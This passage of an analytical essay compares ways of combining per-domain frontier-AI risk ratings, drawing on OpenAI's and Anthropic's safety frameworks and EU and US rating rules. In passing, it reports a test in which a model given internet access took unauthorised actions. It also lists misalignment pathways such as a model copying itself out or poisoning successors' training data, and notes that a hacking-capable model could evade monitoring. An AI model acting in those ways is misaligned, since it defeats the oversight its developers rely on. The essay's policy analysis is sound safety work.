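| Cybersecurity | Makes skilled attackers much more productive, for example by more than halving the time for key tasks | Develops valuable attacks on well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan |
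| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps existing experts create a known threat | Helps people with basic training create a threat, or enables an expert to develop a new one |
| Persuasion | Persuades as well as typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Persuades as well as a "country-wide change agent" |
| Model autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks in a small practice project | Does open-ended machine-learning work that is a significant step towards improving itself |

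Medium ratings in different domains probably don't represent equally serious harms. OpenAI expected a model rated medium for persuasion to help with biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and ordinary scams. In the weapons domain, medium meant that a model could help an expert make a chemical or biological weapon. Either rating would have made GPT-4o medium overall. OpenAI did call its thresholds speculative. Its later decision that persuasion didn't belong among severe harms also suggests that medium hadn't meant the same thing in every domain.

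The 2025 definitions are more uniform. In every domain, High means that a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, while Critical means that it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. But severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, and OpenAI thinks a Critical biological capability could lead to millions of deaths, so two domains can meet the same definition even if the potential harm differs a thousandfold.

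A model reaches High in AI self-improvement when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The threshold is an early warning that progress may be speeding up and that the company needs to invest in safety and security before self-improvement becomes Critical. Reaching it does not directly kill anyone, whereas High in biology means that a novice could get meaningful help with making a known weapon.

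### Matching levels by the response

A defender of the rule could reply that levels in different domains are comparable if they lead to the same action, even when the harms differ in size. In 2023, high after safeguards meant in every domain that OpenAI could not release the model, and medium meant that it could. The levels are therefore comparable for someone who only wants to know whether the model can be released.

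Letting the worst domain decide works if a given risk level calls for the same response in every domain. By 2025 this was no longer true. OpenAI's requirements for models at the High level, for example, differed by domain.

| Domain at High | Security against theft | Safeguards against misuse before outside release | Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
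| Biology and chemistry | required | required | not listed |
| Cybersecurity | required | required | required |
| AI self-improvement | required | not listed | not listed |

"High overall" would tell OpenAI's staff to protect the model from theft, but to find out what else they had to do they would need to know which domain was High. Misalignment safeguards appear in the cybersecurity row because a model that is good at hacking could get past the monitoring and isolation that the company relies on to control all its other risks. (A separate provision calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model combines High capability in any domain with the ability to act for long periods by itself.)

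The Critical level looked more promising because in 2025 it called for the same response in all three domains, which was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. Once a model reached that level, though, the safeguards had to be specific to the domain. OpenAI describes protections against cyber abuse for Astra, along with alignment work and monitoring. Filters for cyberattacks would not protect against a model that could design a new pathogen, so a Critical rating in biology would need different protections.

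Defining risk levels by the responses they trigger can also lead to circular reasoning. If a developer defines "high" as the level at which it won't release a model, it can't then give a high rating as its reason for not releasing one, because the rating only repeats the decision. The reason has to be something about the danger, and the developer must have compared dangers across domains when it set each threshold. Defining levels this way moves that comparison to an earlier stage, where outsiders are less likely to see it.

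The reply does work for a scale with only two levels, acceptable and unacceptable. "Unacceptable without more safeguards" can mean the same in biology as in cyber, provided the developer has justified each threshold. The worst-domain rule then requires every domain to pass. Using the rule to say that one released model is more dangerous than another still requires comparing the harms across domains.

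### What disappears behind the worst rating

If the worst domain sets the overall rating, then with three levels and four domains, 65 of the 81 possible sets of ratings are high overall, 15 are moderate and one is low. Real ratings aren't spread evenly over these sets, but the rule still discards a lot of information. A model that is high in biology alone gets the same overall rating as one that is high in all four domains.

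Model A could therefore become much more dangerous without any change in its overall rating. Its cyber, autonomy and misalignment risks could all rise from low to high, and A would still be rated high overall. Making A safer might not change the rating either. If A were high in both biology and cyber, removing the cyber risk completely would leave it high overall. A developer whose board looked only at the overall rating would have a reason to work on the worst domain and neglect the rest, even if that domain was the hardest to improve.

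In OpenAI's November ratings, GPT-6.2 Astra is in a higher tier than GPT-6.2 Sol for AI self-improvement, but both are Critical in cybersecurity. Taking the highest capability rating would make both Critical overall and hide the difference. Because Critical is the top of the scale, every new OpenAI model that is Critical in cybersecurity would get the same worst-domain capability score, whatever its ratings in biology or self-improvement. A score based on the risk remaining after safeguards could still change, but OpenAI would have to rate that risk on a comparable scale.

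The rule can even give two models the same overall rating when one is at least as dangerous in every domain and more dangerous in some. Suppose a new filter reduces A's biological risk from high to moderate. B is now as dangerous as A in biology and more dangerous in the other three domains, but both are moderate overall. Leximin, the refinement that compares the second-worst domains when the worst ones tie, would rank B as more dangerous. But a single overall rating still wouldn't show the board which domains had improved. The simplest solution is to publish the four domain ratings next to the overall one and require an explanation whenever any of them gets worse.

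### One wrong rating is enough

The worst-domain rule is very sensitive to overestimates of risk. Suppose a model is truly below "high" in all four domains, but each assessment has a 5% chance of wrongly rating it high. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one assessment makes this mistake, and so makes the overall verdict wrong, is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. With ten domains, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%.

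To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the assessor would have to reduce the rate in each domain to about 1.3% with four domains, or 0.5% with ten. That could require much more testing. The same arithmetic applies to tests within a domain. If a model fails when any one of twelve independent comparisons gives a bad result, and each comparison has a 5% false-alarm rate, the domain will have a false alarm 46% of the time.

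Independence is a strong assumption, because the same staff often use the same methods in several domains. The overall false-alarm rate would be 5% if the four errors always happened together and 20% if they never did, so the 18.5% figure is close to the worst case for four domains. For ten domains, the worst case is 50%.

If a model is truly high in biology alone and the assessor has a 20% chance of missing this, the overall verdict has about the same chance of being wrong. The chance is slightly lower because a false alarm in another domain could produce the right verdict by accident. If the model is high in two domains, each with a 20% chance of being missed, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing both is only 4%. A false alarm in any one domain can therefore make the overall verdict too high, but the rule misses a model that is dangerous in several domains only if the assessor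 misses all of them.

Accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer risks may be worthwhile. A false alarm can cost a company a few months of sales and some extra testing, while a missed biological risk could kill millions of people. The company should still recheck the rating that produced a "high" verdict, especially if it was borderline. It should also repeat tests whose results favor a release, because if it rechecks only the ratings that block one, it will correct its false alarms but not its misses.

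### Rivers, lakes and government computers

The European Union has used a worst-element rule to assess its waters since the Water Framework Directive of 2000. Biologists rate groups such as fish, invertebrates and algae in five classes, from high to bad, by how far each has departed from nearly undisturbed conditions. The ecological status of the river or lake is the lowest of these classes, a rule known as "one out, all out". A water body also fails on chemical status if a single listed pollutant exceeds its limit.

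The European Environment Agency's 2018 assessment, *European waters*, shows how letting the worst result decide can affect a large set of ratings. The agency compiled national monitoring reports on about 111,000 surface water bodies. Of these, 38% had good chemical status, 46% failed, and 16% had unknown status. Mercury and a few other persistent pollutants found almost everywhere caused most of the failures. Without them, only 3% of the water bodies would have failed.

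These figures show that one widespread problem can make tens of thousands of different places look alike. They don't show that the rule was wrong, since a lake with too much mercury has a real problem. They also don't measure how many failures came from faulty measurements, because the agency collected official classifications and had no independent record of each lake's true state. A Critical cyber rating shared by every new model would likewise make different models look alike. Since 2013, EU law has allowed countries to publish separate maps for the persistent pollutants, so that readers can see the state of the water apart from those pollutants.

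An overall rating set by the worst domain can hide decline in the others. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem in 2015, when it ruled on a plan to deepen the river Weser in Germany for shipping. It held that a water body deteriorates as soon as any one of its quality elements drops by a class, even if the overall class stays the same. If an element is already in the lowest class, any further decline counts as deterioration. An AI developer could likewise let the worst domain decide the overall rating and have a separate rule against letting any other domain get worse.

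The United States uses a similar method, called the high water mark, for government computers. Under FIPS 199, a federal standard from 2004, agencies rate the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low (limited), moderate (serious) or high (severe or catastrophic). In the standard's example, a power plant's control system holds sensor readings and routine administrative information. The sensor readings are high for integrity and availability but have no confidentiality requirement, while the administrative information is low for all three. Taking the highest level for each property gives the system an initial rating of low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate because they think this more realistically reflects the harm if information about the system itself got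 out.

A companion standard, FIPS 200, then takes the highest of these three ratings as the level of the whole system, so the power plant's system is rated high. The worst-domain rule has a better foundation here than it had at OpenAI in 2023, because agencies define the levels for all three kinds of failure by the same scale of harm. But the overall level hides the lower rating for confidentiality. The separate US rules for national security systems, CNSSI 1253, skip this final step and keep the three ratings apart so that agencies can choose protections for each.

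### How secure is the verdict on A and B?

A is rated more dangerous than B only because of its biology rating. If that rating is one level too high, A's biology risk is moderate and the two models tie. Mistakes in A's other three domain ratings cannot lower its overall rating.

B is more exposed to false alarms because it is moderate in four domains. If each of those has an independent 5% chance of wrongly receiving a high rating, B has an 18.5% chance of tying with A. A model that was moderate in biology and low elsewhere would have only about a 5% chance, assuming that errors never exceed one level. Yet if the assessors make no mistakes, the rule gives B and that model the same verdict, even though B has a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe in each of four domains rather than in just one.

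## Judging each domain separately and calling the whole acceptable

A developer can set a separate limit for each domain and accept a model only if it stays within all of them. It can do this even if it can't say whether "high" in biology is as bad as "high" in cyber. Let *xᵢ* be the finding in domain *i*, and let *Aᵢ* be the set of findings the developer would accept there. The model passes if and only if *xᵢ* is in *Aᵢ* for every *i*.

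With only two levels, acceptable and unacceptable, this method is the same as the worst-domain rule. With more levels, the worst-domain rule needs a common scale to compare a biology finding with a cyber finding. Separate limits require no such comparison, so the assessor can state each one in whatever terms suit the evidence, such as an odds ratio for biology and a pace of research for autonomy.

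The drawback is that the rule doesn't rank models. If the limit in every domain is "moderate", A fails because of its biology rating and B passes. If the limit is "low", both fail, and the rule doesn't determine which is more dangerous.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July contains thresholds of this kind. For known chemical and biological weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, it crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a specialist whose expertise only hundreds of people in the world share. For misalignment, it crosses the threshold if it has enough access, independence and capacity for subterfuge to make serious sabotage plausible. The thresholds have no common unit, but an assessor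 can answer yes or no to each.

Crossing one of the thresholds doesn't automatically stop a release. Anthropic recommends that a developer in that position make a strong argument that its models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It also says it can't commit to following its own recommendations unless other developers do the same.

Separate limits suit the way developers organise their work. Virologists can judge biological risk without having a view on automated research, and when a domain fails, the developer knows immediately which safeguards need attention. A developer can add a fifth domain without revising the other four. It is much less clear what a developer can conclude about overall risk when every domain passes.

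### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can choose to sign the code as a way to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The experts who drafted the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory identifies its systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. It analyses each one and determines whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.

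Measure 4.1 covers how a developer decides whether risks are acceptable. The developer defines criteria for each risk, normally a series of tiers based on what the model can do, and explains how it will use them to determine whether each risk and the "overall systemic risk" are acceptable. It then applies the criteria to each risk, with a safety margin for problems such as weak tests or safeguards that users get around. The measure has no separate criterion for the overall risk and no method for getting from the individual results to an overall one.

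A developer could fill this gap by treating the overall risk as acceptable whenever each individual risk is. It could also add a limit on the total, or allow only a certain number of domains to be close to their limits at once. The measure seems to permit all of these, but it requires the developer to justify how its criteria ensure that the overall risk is acceptable. A developer that only checks each domain against its own limit should therefore have to show that the limits are low enough for the combined risk to be tolerable. The safety margin would be a natural place to account for this, for example by halving each limit if the number of domains doubles.

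### Anthropic's ratings and its overall conclusion

Anthropic assessed four categories of risk in its February report. One of them, sabotage, corresponds to misalignment, and two are biological.

| Category | What could go wrong | Rating in February |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions and makes a later catastrophe more likely | very low but not negligible |
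| Automated research | AI accelerates research so much that it upsets the balance of power, or causes a catastrophe through dangerous goals of its own | very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with limited resources obtain such weapons | very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Teams with more resources create weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | low, with substantial uncertainty |

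Section 6.3 of the report, "Overall risk assessment and risk-benefit determination," is two sentences long. In the first, Anthropic says the risks are low for each of its priority threat models, with a caveat about speeding up AI development elsewhere. In the second, it concludes that its work passes a cost-benefit test because the work keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things. Anthropic never gives the four risks a combined rating. Its policy requires an overall risk assessment and an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks, but has no rule for combining the domains.

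Anthropic lists benefits including useful applications of its models, safety practices that other companies can copy, and better information for governments and the public. Its examples include discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits and research on preventing jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic doesn't estimate the total value of these benefits, and it expects its argument to depend more on them if risks rise.

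That makes Anthropic's procedure more permissive than a strict rule of separate limits. A model that fails in one domain is unacceptable under the strict rule however useful it is, but large enough benefits could justify it under a cost-benefit test. The policy makes this harder when Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that other developers' systems pose similar risks anyway. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must then approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

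By August, misalignment and automated research had both risen to "low", and no category was rated higher. Anthropic raised the misalignment rating because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, which it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In three of them, a misconfigured outside test environment gave Claude models internet access. In another, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

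Anthropic raised the rating only because it was uncertain about its arguments, which it thought probably still supported "very low". This can be reasonable because the chance that an argument is wrong can account for most of the estimated risk. Suppose a developer is 90% sure of an argument that the yearly risk is 0.05%, and thinks the risk would be 5% if the argument were wrong. Its estimate should then be 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.55%, which is eleven times 0.05%.

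Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic again concluded that, overall, its continued development passed a cost-benefit test, and comments that the company obviously can't be objective about this. The conclusion also covers models that aren't on sale. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company's staff were using the unreleased Model 2 heavily. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release.

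A rule that only checks whether each risk is low can't register changes below that limit. Suppose "very low" meant a yearly chance of 0.05% and "low" meant 0.5%. The four February ratings would then add up to 0.65%, and four ratings of "low" would add up to 2%. The total would have tripled while every domain continued to pass. (Some of this increase would be a correction, because Anthropic later decided that "very low" had been wrong for known weapons even in February.)

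### What the conclusion assumes

Anthropic doesn't set out its reasoning as a formal argument. To get from its ratings to the conclusion that the total risk is tolerable, though, a reader has to accept four premises:

1. The risk in each category is low.
2. The list of categories leaves out no important risk.
3. Risks that are low individually are tolerable together.
4. The ratings already take account of ways in which one risk can increase another.

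In a May 2026 review, METR accepted the rating for automated research but not Anthropic's case for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used Claude Opus 4.6, the model being rated. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. More fundamentally, Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate AI research before it could do all of it.

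METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on the original report alone. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. So the rating was probably right, but Anthropic's report alone didn't give readers good reason to believe it. Anthropic's July policy covers at least part of METR's point about acceleration, since a doubling in the pace of AI progress now crosses the threshold even if people still do some of the work.

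METR checked one domain here. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues checked a different domain in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic's policy allows it to divide a report among outside reviewers according to their expertise. This makes sense for technical sections, but it could leave nobody reviewing the step that combines them. The policy does ask for outside comment on the overall level of risk, but a reviewer who has worked on only one section is badly placed to give it.

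The list's completeness is harder to check. Anthropic explains its choice of threat models in an appendix to the February report. It looks for threats that are likely, potentially very damaging, and give AI a clear role, and it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage. It gives lower priority to types of attack that have been rare or less damaging, unless it has specific reasons to think AI will change this. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether a threat would give early warning. Anthropic argues that focusing on a few risks leads to better safeguards than spreading its efforts over many.

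These are good reasons for choosing what to work on first, but they don't show that the remaining risks are small in total. Suppose four priority risks each have a yearly probability of 0.5%, and twenty others each have one of 0.1%. A sensible ranking would put the four first, but the probabilities in each group add up to 2%.

The criterion about past damage probably explains why cyber isn't on the list, since cyberattacks are common but have not so far killed people on the scale of a pandemic. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd and thinks Anthropic needs to deal with cyber in practice anyway. He also notes that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because of cybersecurity incidents, even though the report doesn't assess cyber directly. In September, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released. But because the risk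 report has no cyber category, no cyber result can by itself contradict the statement that each risk is low.

Conversely, OpenAI's list includes cyber but not misalignment. The same model could therefore pass every domain on one company's list and fail one on the other's, even if both companies agreed on all the test results.

Anthropic mentions another risk that has no category. By building powerful models, it may help other developers build theirs sooner. They can train their models on Claude's outputs, learn from leaks, or attract investment because Anthropic has shown that there is money to be made. Their models may have weaker safeguards. Anthropic calls these effects "meaningful caveats" to its findings of low risk. It isn't sure whether acceleration makes the world safer overall, because it leaves less time for safety research and regulation but may preserve democracies' lead over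 authoritarian states. That uncertainty is reasonable, but under separate limits, an effect without a category has no limit to exceed, so it can't lead to a rejection however large it turns out to be.

The same problem of completeness arises inside a single domain. Anthropic's misalignment assessment uses a list of eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company or poisoning the training data of its successors. Mowshowitz objects that having an answer to all eight is reassuring only if the list works like a held-out test, a set of cases the developer didn't have in mind when it designed its defences. Otherwise the developer has prepared for the listed threats, and its answers are little evidence that it could handle a ninth. He is more willing to accept such a list for weapons production, where an attacker may have to complete a fixed set of steps.

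The premise that risks do not increase one another is doubtful because Anthropic defines sabotage partly by its effect on other risks. Its example is a model that makes a global catastrophe 50% more likely. If the biology team estimates a yearly risk of 1% by assuming that no model will interfere with the company's safeguards, such interference could raise the actual risk to 1.5% without changing the biology rating.

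### How much four small risks can add up to

Whether low risks are tolerable together depends on the total risk, which must lie within a certain range. Let *p₁* to *p₄* be the yearly probabilities of a catastrophe in the four domains, and let the total risk, *P*, be the probability of at least one catastrophe in a year.

*P* can't be smaller than the largest of the four probabilities, because every year with a biological catastrophe, for example, is also a year with at least one catastrophe. And it can't be larger than their sum. Adding the four probabilities includes every year in which something goes wrong, but counts a year with two catastrophes twice. Therefore

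max(*p₁*, *p₂*, *p₃*, *p₄*) ≤ *P* ≤ *p₁* + *p₂* + *p₃* + *p₄*.

If four risks are each 1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is between 1% and 4%. Over 10,000 years under the same conditions, with each type of catastrophe happening in 100 of them, there would be 100 bad years (1%) if all four types always happened in the same years, and 400 (4%) if no two ever did. If the four are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.94%, which is close to the maximum.

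The lower end of the range isn't necessarily better. Bad years would be rarer, but each would bring four catastrophes instead of one, and the world might be less able to recover.

These bounds hold however the risks are related, but they depend on each probability being correct. If accounting for sabotage raises the biology estimate from 1% to 1.5%, the upper bound rises from 4% to 4.5%.

Applied to the two invented models, with a limit of 1% in every domain, the rule rejects A and accepts B.

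| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk in one domain | 3% | 1% |
| Sum of the four risks | 3.3% | 4% |
| At least one catastrophe, if independent | 3.29% | 3.94% |
| Verdict with a 1% limit in each domain | rejected | accepted |

If the risks are independent, B, the accepted model, is more likely to cause a catastrophe than the rejected one, but if B's four risks nearly always occur together, B is less likely to cause one. The rule accepts B in both cases. It would also reject a model with a 1.1% biological risk and no other risk, although B could be almost four times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

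A developer can keep the total risk below 1% by choosing domain limits that add up to 1%. With four domains, the limits could be 0.25% each, or 0.7% for biology and 0.1% for each of the others. With ten domains and equal limits, each would be 0.1%. Unless the limits are chosen with the total in mind, passing every domain separately doesn't guarantee that the total is below 1%.

An assessor who describes a risk as low should also say over what period, because yearly risk accumulates. If B's yearly risk stayed at 4% and the years were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. At 1% a year, it would be a little under 10%.

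The bounds on false alarms under the worst-domain rule also apply to errors in the ratings. A verdict that every domain passes depends on all four ratings being right, and a developer that is 90% sure of each rating can be only 60% to 90% sure that all four are right.

To apply this to Anthropic's ratings, we would need a number for "low". Mowshowitz notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definition, and he would be inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium". The August report does contain some figures for novel weapons. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's estimates of the chance of catastrophe per decade range from 1 in 20,000 to 2%.

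If all four categories were at that high end, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be between 2% and 8% per decade. Anthropic hasn't claimed that the other three are that high, and the figure for novel weapons may well be lower. Mowshowitz thinks it could be higher, and that even 2% would make the risk extremely important to contain. An assessor who was comfortable with 2% might reasonably object to 8%, and people can't tell from four separate ratings of "low" which figure the developer is asking them to accept.

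### Dividing one domain into two

With separate limits, the same model with the same safeguards can pass or fail depending on where the developer draws the lines between domains. Suppose that Anthropic's two weapons categories, known and novel chemical and biological weapons, each carry a 0.8% yearly risk of catastrophe, that no single event belongs to both categories, and that the two catastrophes never happen in the same year. The model fails if the developer treats the categories as one domain with a 1% limit, because the combined risk is 1.6%, but passes if the developer treats them as two domains with a 1% limit each.

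Adding domains also weakens the guarantee about the total. Four domains with limits of 1% allow a total of up to 4%, while five allow up to 5%. A developer can get any risk *p* past a limit *t* by dividing it into enough parts that each is no larger than *t*. Model A fails on biology with a risk of 3%, but if the developer divided biology into four separate risks of 0.75% each, A would pass in all seven domains with the same total risk of 3.3%.

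It makes sense to analyse known and novel weapons separately. Anthropic expects people with few resources to pursue known weapons and better-equipped teams to pursue novel ones. In February it had filters and access controls for known weapons, while for novel ones it mainly monitored what its models could do. An assessor who lumped the two together might miss a weakness in one of them. By August, Anthropic discussed both in a single part of its report, and Mowshowitz summarises Anthropic's view of the biological risk as low but not negligible. Neither arrangement is wrong. Dividing a domain causes a problem only if the developer adds a new limit each time and never checks the total.

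Other domains could be divided just as easily. Anthropic treats automated research as a single category, but its policy mentions energy, robotics, weapons development and AI as fields where rapid progress could be dangerous. Each of the eight misalignment pathways could have its own limit, which would allow up to eight times as much risk as one limit for the whole domain. Anthropic discusses the pathways individually but rates misalignment as a whole.

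The August estimate for novel weapons shows how large the effect can be. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic puts the chance that a given group tries to create such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon or accidentally releases it at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying the highest figures gives 0.2% per decade for one group, and multiplying the lowest gives 1 in 200,000. Anthropic's range for the total is ten times higher at both ends, which suggests that it allowed for about ten such groups. An assessor with a limit of 1% per decade would accept the risk from each group, even at the high end, but would reject the 2% risk from all ten.

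Developers can prevent this by dividing the limit along with the domain. If biology as a whole has a limit of 1%, known and novel weapons could each have a limit of 0.5%, or any other pair that adds up to 1%. Splitting the domain would then not raise the total risk allowed. But this works only for limits that are probabilities. Developers can't halve a limit such as "does not significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree", so to control the total they have to estimate probabilities, which separate limits had let them avoid.

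## Weighted scores

A developer that has no probabilities to add up can still score each domain and add the scores. The overall score is then

*S* = *w₁v₁* + *w₂v₂* + *w₃v₃* + *w₄v₄*,

where *vᵢ* is the score in domain *i*, with higher scores for more danger, and *wᵢ* is that domain's weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so *S* is a weighted average.

Weighted scores make sense only if every step on a domain's scale is equally bad. If low, moderate and high score 1, 2 and 3, the rise from low to moderate must be exactly as bad as the rise from moderate to high. The weights then determine how steps in different domains compare. A developer that gives biology a weight of 0.4 and cyber a weight of 0.2 is treating one step up in biology as equal to two steps up in cyber, even if nobody there considered that comparison.

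The formula also assumes that a step in one domain is equally bad whatever the ratings in the others. This is doubtful for cyber and misalignment, because a misaligned model that is good at hacking could get past the developer's monitoring. The developer could add a term for this interaction, such as a constant times the cyber score times the misalignment score, but it would then have to estimate the constant as well.

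### Why "importance" gives the wrong weights

The natural way to set weights is to ask how important each domain is, but this leaves out how much risk one point stands for in each domain. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (Eight to Late, 2009) gives an example from project management in which financial, technical and organisational risk get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, possibly because the project's sponsor is the chief financial officer. Such weights are subjective, but the omission would remain even if everyone agreed that, for example, biology is more important than cyber.

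Suppose a developer scores each domain from 0 (no risk) to 1 (the highest yearly chance of catastrophe on that domain's scale). That maximum is 3% for biology and 1% for each of the other three domains. The board thinks biology is by far the most important domain, so it gives biology a weight of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. A then scores 0.73 and B 0.53, so A ranks as more dangerous.

The following year, the developer extends the biology scale to 30%, to leave room for more dangerous models. Biology is as important as before, so the board keeps the weights. But each percentage point of biological risk now counts for a tenth as much, and the verdict reverses.

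| Biology scale and weights | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3%, biology weighted 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Up to 30%, biology still weighted 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Up to 30%, biology weighted 0.96 to match the longer scale | 0.100 | 0.073 |

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the theory behind such formulas in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). In their theory, a domain's weight is the value of moving that domain from one end of its scale to the other while the rest stay fixed, so the weight has to increase if the scale is extended to cover a wider range.

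Swing weighting puts this into practice. The assessor imagines a model at the bottom of every scale and asks which domain, if raised alone to the top of its scale, would make the model most dangerous. That swing gets 100 points, and the assessor rates the others against it. If biology gets 100, cyber 20, and autonomy and misalignment 40 each, dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. With scores of 1, 2 and 3, A and B both come out at 2.

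If steps are equal, A is more dangerous than B exactly when the biology swing is worse than the other three swings put together. Experts can argue about that comparison, whereas the question "how important is biology?" is too vague to have a right answer.

Swing weighting still requires an assessor to compare dangers across domains, but it reduces the number of comparisons. With four domains, each rated low, moderate or high, the assessor needs seven judgements: three ratios between the weights, and the position of "moderate" between low and high in each domain. If the domains don't interact, these judgements determine the order of all 3,240 pairs of different rating combinations.

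A developer who takes a plain average is still choosing weights, because a plain average weights every score equally. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, gives three percentages for Google's Gemini 4 Neon: 5.7% for chemical misuse, 6.2% for biological misuse and 8.0% for reward hacking. The first two are the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with a weapon, and the third is the share of runs in which the model cheated on an ordinary task. Averaging them gives 6.6%, but this treats one more cheat per hundred runs as equal to one more successful bioweapon jailbreak per hundred attempts.

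### Same ratings, new numbers, opposite verdict

Good weights don't help if the scores are arbitrary. Even if all four domains have equal weights and "high" is equally bad in each, the verdict can change depending on the numbers chosen for the levels.

| Scores for low, moderate, high | Model A | Model B | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.5 | (2 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 2.0 | B |
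| 1, 10, 100 | (100 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 25.75 | (10 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 4 = 10 | A |

The second set of scores would be right if each level were ten times as dangerous as the level below, even though it may look extreme. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 look neutral only because people are used to counting that way.

Whether A or B comes out as more dangerous depends on the weight of biology, *w*, and on how far "moderate" lies along the way from low to high, expressed as a fraction *m*. If the same scores apply in every domain, A is more dangerous whenever *w* is larger than *m*. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 make *m* 0.5, while scores of 1, 10 and 100 make it about 0.09. Equal weights make *w* 0.25, so B is more dangerous on the first set of scores and A on the second. On the invented percentages for A and B, *m* is about 0.31, so B is slightly more dangerous with equal weights.

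Splitting a domain can also change this verdict. If the developer splits biology into four domains and A is high in each, A's average on the 1, 2, 3 scale rises from 1.5 to 2.14 and overtakes B's. A's average stays at 1.5 if the developer divides biology's original weight among the four new domains.

### Limiting compensation

On the 1, 2, 3 scale, A averages 1.5, the same as a model with two moderate and two low ratings. A's three low ratings offset its high biological risk, so a reader who sees only the average can't tell the two models apart. Score designers can limit this offsetting in several ways.

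A geometric mean multiplies the *n* scores and takes the *n*th root, which pulls the result towards the smallest score. The United Nations has calculated its Human Development Index this way since 2010, so that a country can't fully make up for poor health with high income. But the method limits compensation only when high scores are good. When high scores mean danger, low scores offset a high one even more than they do in an ordinary average. With scores of 1, 10 and 100, A's geometric mean is 3.2 and B's is 10, although A's ordinary average was much higher.

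The assessor should therefore use safety scores. If low risk scores 3, moderate 2 and high 1, A's ordinary average is 2.5 and B's is 2. A's geometric mean is 2.28, which is closer to B's 2 but still safer. If the assessor instead scores the levels 2, 1 and 0, A's geometric mean falls to 0 and B's is 1, so A is now rated more dangerous. Subtracting one point from every score doesn't affect a comparison of ordinary averages, but it can reverse a comparison of geometric means. The assessor therefore needs a reason for where the scale places zero.

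Using probabilities as scores gives the combined score a meaning outside the formula. If each safety score is the chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe in that domain, and the risks are independent, the product of the four scores is the chance of a year with no catastrophe in any domain. That chance is 96.7% for A and 96.1% for B, so B is slightly more dangerous.

A veto is blunter. The developer calculates the weighted score but rejects any model with a high rating, whatever its score. Model A is rejected, while B remains acceptable with a score of 2.0. This prevents the worst kind of compensation, but the result changes abruptly at the boundary of a high rating. If a small improvement moved A's biology rating from high to moderate, A would go from being rejected to having an average of 1.25, far better than B, even though the model had hardly changed. A developer that uses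 a veto should therefore check borderline ratings especially carefully.

A developer can also apply separate limits like those in the previous section as minimum standards, and score only the models that pass. If the standard is "moderate or better", the result for A and B is the same as with the veto. The advantage over a veto is that the standards don't have to use the ratings, and the score only has to cover the range that is left. (The swing weights then have to be worked out again, because the scales are shorter.)

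Minimum standards can't limit the overall score by themselves, but the developer can also set a maximum for it. If every domain had to be moderate or better and the average could be no higher than 1.75, A would fail on biology and B would fail on the average. The most sensible use of a weighted score in release decisions seems to be catching models like B, which pass in every domain but are still dangerous overall. This works only if the numbers behind the ratings are defensible.

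### Concordia AI's risk indices

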